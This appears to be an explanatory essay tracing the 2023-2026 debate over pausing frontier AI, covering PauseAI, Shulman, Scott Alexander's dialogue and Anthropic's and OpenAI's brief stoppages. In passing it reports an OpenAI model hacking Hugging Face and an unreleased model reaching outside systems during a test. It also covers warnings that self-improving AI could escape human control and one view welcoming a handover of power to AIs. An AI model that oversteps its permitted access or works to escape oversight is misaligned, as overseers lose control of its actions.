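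Mowshowitz also thought "e/acc" hid differences among the people who used it. Beff had written that the movement had no particular loyalty to biological life, and Mowshowitz took this to mean that Beff would accept human extinction. Some readers said this misrepresented Beff. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which only about 15 per cent of Twitter users with the label endorsed that position.

### Why some effective altruists opposed a pause

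Some effective altruists thought it was too early to campaign for a pause. People at several organisations privately told Elmore to wait for a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to win over the public without much campaigning. She replied in The Inside View that lasting movements need people who have organised beforehand, and that the first warning might be the catastrophe itself.

Others, such as Matthew Barnett, preferred a different policy. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he noted that scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while other moratoriums became permanent bans. He thought that effective altruists who campaigned for a "generic pause" would make a permanent pause more likely. He was partly objecting to how vague the word "pause" is.

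Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried about how public campaigning would affect safety research. In a comment during the 2023 debate, he imagined two futures for the field. In one, the people who understood AI models best gathered around AI safety, and governments could hire them when the public demanded regulation. In the other, safety came to resemble the environmental movement, with a wider reach but few of the best researchers. He said someone had already called a friend of his "worse than Hitler". He admitted he was caricaturing both futures, and he thought public campaigns for strong rules could be valuable. Another commenter replied that he had misread the campaigners, who had not given up on technical research but now expected dangerous AI sooner and doubted the research would be ready in time.

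Some critics mainly disliked the campaigning. In a forum thread that invited criticism of PauseAI, one accused it of copying the climate movement without having the scientific consensus that movement has. Another called its protests "juvenile" and cited a chant that Demis Hassabis was "reckless". Someone replied that this was tame for a protest chant. The critic who disliked the chant also said he was unsure whether pausing AI was a good idea, so calling him an anti-pauser would mistake a complaint about tactics for opposition to a pause.

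### Which side was Carl Shulman on?

Carl Shulman, a researcher influential in effective altruism, did not sign the six-month letter and later explained why in an interview. He said a pause would be "much more impactful later on", and that pausing early, especially voluntarily, might use up the chance to pause when it mattered more. He thought an early pause was "probably bad on the merits". Even if it did some good, he would have put it "quite far down the list" of things to ask of politicians, below alignment research and government supervision of the labs. But he said he might think differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, which he thought "much more suitable". He was also enthusiastic about requiring companies to report the training of powerful new models to the government.

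In June 2025 the forum user Denkenberger guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists (members of an overlapping online community) would not support a pause, and gave Shulman as an example. Elmore replied that Shulman had not said this, and that he had recently messaged her to explain that he meant unilateral pauses would be bad, a view she still partly disagreed with. She added that PauseAI did not advocate unilateral pauses, although its October 2024 proposal had urged individual countries to pause immediately. Denkenberger then quoted the interview and concluded that Shulman might support a universal pause but would prefer it later.

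Denkenberger's reading fits the published words better. Shulman's point about timing applies to pauses in general, and he said only that it applied more strongly to voluntary ones. But Elmore was right that he had not rejected every pause, and only she had seen the message. Neither label covers everything Shulman said, because he was an anti-pauser on the six-month letter but might be a pauser on a great-power treaty. The interview doesn't make clear whether he would want one to start immediately.

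The argument then moved from Shulman to Denkenberger, who suggested that society might get only one chance to pause and should perhaps save it until AI was speeding up its own development. Elmore called the idea of a single chance "asinine", saying that a pause becomes more popular as people get used to it. She also told him that he was looking for permission to keep following a corrupt strategy. He had not yet given his own opinion, and later said he was very uncertain. A moderator asked Elmore to step back from the thread, and she said she would stop commenting.

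### The demand to declare a side

Connor Leahy and a co-author, Gabe, had made the serious argument behind Elmore's anger soon after AI companies began adopting responsible scaling policies. They said they kept meeting safety researchers who privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly asked only for what seemed achievable. Politicians then heard that most experts accepted continued development, and the few who called for a stop looked like extremists. Leahy and Gabe called the researchers' silence lying. They complained that researchers who blamed the limits of acceptable opinion for their silence were themselves setting those limits, and that the companies racing to build AGI benefited.

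Commenters objected to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour and honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most of these researchers believed in a stop at all, and worried that people would start treating ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. That is a real danger, because outsiders can't easily tell a researcher who is hiding a belief from one who doesn't hold it.

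Still, Leahy and Gabe had a point about silence. One commenter recalled that in May 2023 a senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but the senator then turned to jobs, and Altman talked about those. In Elmore's 2025 thread, Esben Kran, who worked with AI companies on safety, described policy professionals as "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he had struggled with the same pressure when he worked at OpenAI.

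In a late 2025 fundraising post, Elmore predicted that effective altruism would split into factions for and against the AI industry. A commenter replied that people mostly differed in their estimates of how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research people could do inside the labs, and how likely catastrophe was. The commenter accepted that money and loyalty might distort people's judgement, but thought it "bad epistemics" to act as though the dispute divided the world into "accelerationists" and "pause-ers". This is one of the earliest uses of "pause-er" found in searches.

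Elmore answered that the estimates rested on assumptions her critics no longer noticed, such as the belief that safety work requires good relations with the labs. She also said they judged PauseAI a failure unless it won a complete international pause, even though growing support for one could help pass weaker measures. Her first point is plausible, since people who hope to work at a lab have a reason to believe that working there helps. But it doesn't show that their estimates are wrong, and the commenter had asked her for evidence of what PauseAI's campaigning had achieved. The two largely agreed on her second point, since the commenter also thought a large movement would be a success even without a full pause.

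An EA Forum poll, whose results another reader cited under one of Elmore's posts, gave people more than two choices. Thirteen per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold occurred. Another 31 per cent preferred some other regulation, 5 per cent were neutral, and 5 per cent wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab. In total, 39 per cent wanted to halt now, and the share rises to 60 per cent if those who wanted a conditional pause are included. Denkenberger's guess that most effective altruists would not support a pause therefore holds for the forum users who answered only if conditional support is not counted. Elmore's complaint was mainly about influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, whose views the poll did not report separately.

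## The 2026 dispute over who wants a unilateral pause

In March 2026 Scott Alexander published *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue about a proposed agreement between the United States and China to pause AI together. The supporter suggests opening negotiations. The opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally, because China would destroy it. The supporter explains the proposal again and gets the same reply in different words, until someone cuts off the opponent's microphone.

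The supporter sketches a plan in which the American and Chinese governments would agree on a red line (a sign of danger that would start the pause) and green lines (the safeguards they would need to see before ending it). Each would monitor the other's data centres. Companies would slow the training of new models, but people could keep using existing ones. The supporter thinks China has more to gain from a pause than America because China is behind. Even if China refused now, the preparations would be useful after an accident that frightened both governments.

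The supporter says "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and quotes three statements. PauseAI said it was "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China must also sign. Yudkowsky wrote in his book that he did not want any country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". He wanted major powers to say they were willing to stop, and enough of them to do so that none would lose by agreeing. David Krueger, an AI researcher and the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, wanted company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then the rest of the world. He said he focused on America because China had shown more interest in slowing down.

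The quotations are good evidence of what these campaigners ultimately want, but weaker evidence of what they would accept in the meantime. The word "primarily" leaves room for other demands, such as PauseAI's earlier call for individual countries to pause. Krueger's plan begins with companies, and whether that first step would leave America pausing alone depends on which companies agree to it and under what conditions.

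### Was the opponent a straw man?

Many of Alexander's readers thought so. One found it hard to believe that a single debate had gone this way, and called the post "the worst strawman I've ever read". Another replied that discussions with Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, two of the most influential opponents of a pause, had gone almost word for word like this. Zvi Mowshowitz also defended Alexander, writing that there were exceptions and some good objections, but that "the con side" mostly just denied the premise repeatedly.

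Several commenters understood that the proposal was for a mutual pause, and their arguments were better than the opponent's. One reader feared that China would use a pause to build chip factories and then cheat, by which time America's lead might have shrunk from ten years to two, or to nothing. Another expected both governments to want loopholes, and so to knowingly negotiate weak inspections and move their research into secret programmes. Someone answered that this would still slow AI, since secret programmes could not draw on commercial profits or on testing by the public. The second reader replied that safety researchers would then be left studying old public models while the secret ones moved further ahead.

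The most useful comment explained why an opponent might keep talking about unilateral pauses even after the supporter denies wanting one. A government can only propose a multilateral pause, and if the other side refuses, it has to decide whether to pause alone. The reader suspected that many supporters would want it to. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a title that suggests opposition to building AI even if China refuses to pause. The title doesn't prove what Yudkowsky would do, and the passage Alexander quoted points the other way. Whether supporters would pause alone is still a fair question, and the dialogue doesn't answer it.

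### Who would pause alone?

In a forum exchange, someone quoted PauseAI's advice to individual countries and asked whether that meant unilateral pausing. Holly Elmore replied that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do. Speaking for herself and not for PauseAI US, she added that unilateral pauses "would make the world safer compared to no pauses". She argued that if America stopped, its competitors would have no American frontier research to copy and would take longer to make the same discoveries.

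Carl Shulman disagreed with her in the same exchange. He said his earlier published criticisms were of the 2023 letter, which was nominally global but in practice applied only to the leading American lab. His main worry was that an American slowdown without a treaty would narrow the gap between the two countries, leaving each with less time to spend on alignment and less freedom to pause when it matters most. He compared this to nuclear weapons, where he favours treaties that reduce arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy its weapons first and hope others followed.

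Another participant suggested three ways Shulman could be wrong. The country that didn't pause might gain a large enough lead to be careful. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were possible but unlikely. He partly accepted the third, which is also Elmore's argument, but expected the gap to close anyway. He thought most of the slowing would come early, when it would do less good. His disagreement with Elmore depends largely on how much China relies on American research, and neither offered figures for that.

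In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would bind only America. It would halt the building and upgrading of American data centres and ban exports of American AI chips, but companies could still train models in their existing data centres. Asked about China, Sanders said that in a sane world the leaders of the two countries would sit down together, but his bill does not depend on their doing so. In September he went further and called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?", and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely.

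By the end of the year some well-known researchers also wanted to stop first and negotiate afterwards. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published on 1 December, gave the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group wants a unilateral pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, followed by a determined attempt at an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, development would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Alexander's "almost nobody" reasonably described the campaigners he quoted in March, but it doesn't describe the debate in December.

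Alexander had meanwhile begun arguing against unilateral pauses, in a post called "Against SURA". In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accused him of attacking a straw man. Irving means a pause in which a single company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and moves its staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody follows, it starts training again.

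Irving also denied that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others did. Such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies tend not to do. He has a good point, although his own plan needs the same sort of evidence later, when the company has to judge whether its pause has persuaded anyone.

| Person or group | Stop before rivals agree? | What if rivals refuse? |
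|---|---|---|
| Elmore, speaking personally | Yes | Pausing alone is still safer than not pausing |
| AI Futures Project | Yes, to help win a deal | Resume, as slowly as possible without losing to China |
| Irving | Yes, one company can | The company resumes training |
| Krueger | Companies first, conditionally | His list of steps doesn't cover this |
| Shulman | No | Keep the lead, so that a later pause remains possible |

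Irving and Shulman also apply "unilateral" to different things. If one American company pauses, its American rivals can continue, so the country may keep most of its lead over China. Shulman's argument about a tighter race is much stronger against a pause by the whole country than against a pause by one company.

### Supporters with doubts, and opponents with conditions

Mowshowitz fits neither role in Alexander's dialogue. "I do not believe we should pause now," he wrote in March, but he strongly believed that governments should prepare the technology and diplomacy needed to pause later. He wanted ways to track computing power and check that nobody was doing large-scale training. He also opposed a ban on building American data centres. He thought the present course would probably fail. A pause might also go wrong if a reckless government ran it, he thought, but he would take that risk if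 things were going badly enough.

The policy writer Dean Ball was more sceptical, and asked "'Pause' and 'Stop' advocates" how a bilateral pause would work. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted his questions as *A bilateral AI pause?*. He asked what measurable goal would end the pause, who would judge that the countries had reached it, and what would happen if only one of them thought so. He also asked whether America would need capital controls to stop its investors paying for chip factories and AI labs in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke researchers' passports to stop them moving there. He noted that autocracies commonly use both measures, and suggested that the agreement might therefore have to cover every country capable of hosting large data centres.

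PauseAI already wants a treaty that covers every member of the United Nations. Such a treaty would remove most of the need for capital controls and passport bans, because investors and researchers would have nowhere else to go, but it would be much harder to negotiate than a deal between two governments. It is harder to avoid the question of who decides when the pause ends. Alexander's green lines depend on Washington and Beijing being able to agree in advance on what counts as safe, and later on whether that standard has been met.

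One supporter of a pause lost some enthusiasm that summer, after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a pause began to look more likely. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes starting "as an advocate for pause" and becoming warier after a long conversation with antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs.

Antra argued that AI differs from other technologies that governments restrict by treaty. A secret AI is useful every day, so the reward for cheating is enormous, whereas a secret nuclear arsenal has little everyday use and can't deter anyone until a country reveals it. Many people who might find cheaper ways to train AI don't try because they expect the big labs to get there first, and a pause would give them a reason to start. Antra doubted that any ban on training could last more than three or four years without someone breaking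 it, and thought politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift. Antra also feared that a pause would teach AI systems to treat humans as adversaries.

Some of the disagreement was about values. Antra hoped for a rapid transfer of power to benevolent AIs or to combinations of humans and AIs, and valued futures in which humans lose control but other minds flourish. A reader who expects people to die if they lose control can accept the points about cheating and still have good reason to reject that conclusion. Another reader thought a pause could save people only if alignment methods that work on one model also work on the next, in which case it would give researchers time to find good ones.

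The writer and antra ended up closer together than the labels suggest. The writer still wanted to keep a pause available and favoured treaties limiting AI capabilities in 2028, once people had worked out the details. Antra, who opposed a treaty, agreed that AI was moving too fast and later said that labs could usefully restrain themselves without government supervision. Campaigners usually regard such voluntary restraint as the weakest kind of pause. Another commenter on the post complained that "The Pause means all things to all people".

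The word "Pausers" appears in a 2026 reply to a paper by Nick Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence. Bostrom had listed ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm, such as AI companies uniting against the campaigners and sidelining safety researchers. The commenter answered that this was already happening and that "the blame can't be placed on the Pausers". The capital letter makes the campaigners sound like an organised group, but the commenter was defending them, so the word was not an insult here. The opponents still had no settled name. A reader of Alexander's dialogue wrote of "anti-pause arguments", which names the arguments but not the people who make them.

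The commenter also called most of Bostrom's list "strawmen", because a pause that countries broke, or that ended in a sudden jump in capabilities, would be a failed pause. But Bostrom was asking what could happen if people try for a pause, and that includes failing.

### Anthropic's statement and the 2023 letter

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI Builds Itself*. The paper warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that people might then lose control of them. The institute wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause work on frontier models so that alignment research and social institutions could catch up. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one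 country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. The institute promised research on the systems a credible pause would need.

Some headlines presented Anthropic's request for the option to pause as a request for a pause, such as The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause* (2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) called the document a "pause initiative" and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported more accurately that Anthropic thought the leading companies should be ready to slow down.

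The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group that studies internet policy, linked the statement to the 2023 FLI letter. It wrote that Anthropic had "resurfaced the call for a pause" with more rational-sounding arguments but the same fear, and called this a "quasi-doomer revival". It argued that governments would not trust each other enough to stop, that they would resist inspections, and that nobody could enforce an agreement against a large country. IGP also thought Anthropic's proposed research would not help much, because the difficulty is getting rival states to commit. These are serious objections to a global pause, but the comparison with the FLI letter is less convincing, because FLI told labs to stop immediately, while Anthropic set a condition for pausing that nobody had met.

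Another critic, who didn't want AI slowed at all, suggested a test of Anthropic's sincerity. The critic said the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it, and argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing.

### The companies stop, briefly

The companies preferred the word "pacing". In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would "still seem fast". OpenAI said it would support international standards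 for deciding when development should slow or stop.

The industry was divided. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to Amodei. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the companies police themselves, especially when Amodei's company was winning.

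OpenAI had already paused some of its work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) reported that the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

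On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model from theft, and said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

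The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought the figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland expected more from another of Amodei's commitments, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The critic had proposed a stronger version of this in June. If Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI increasingly does AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei's six-week delay could still hurt a company trying to stay ahead of OpenAI, so his description and Lifland's estimate can both be right.

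Both stoppages were unilateral pauses in the sense that one company stopped something while its rivals carried on. A post on the forum LessWrong announced Anthropic's decision under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), although Amodei had written "delayed". One reader asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another thought the company was consistent in wanting every frontier lab slowed, itself included, while being unwilling to stop alone unless it thought disaster was otherwise inevitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of the legislation Amodei proposed but thought Anthropic's safety standards were still "woefully inadequate" for a company racing towards superintelligence.

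Searches found nobody who called OpenAI, Anthropic or their leaders "pausers", and no response to the autumn stoppages from PauseAI's leaders or e/acc's founders. Amodei said the insult his company had received was "doomerism". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that he still considered "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But in the same sentence he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he wanted governments to block the training of models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards. In the 2023 debate, people who set conditions like these counted as supporters of a conditional pause.
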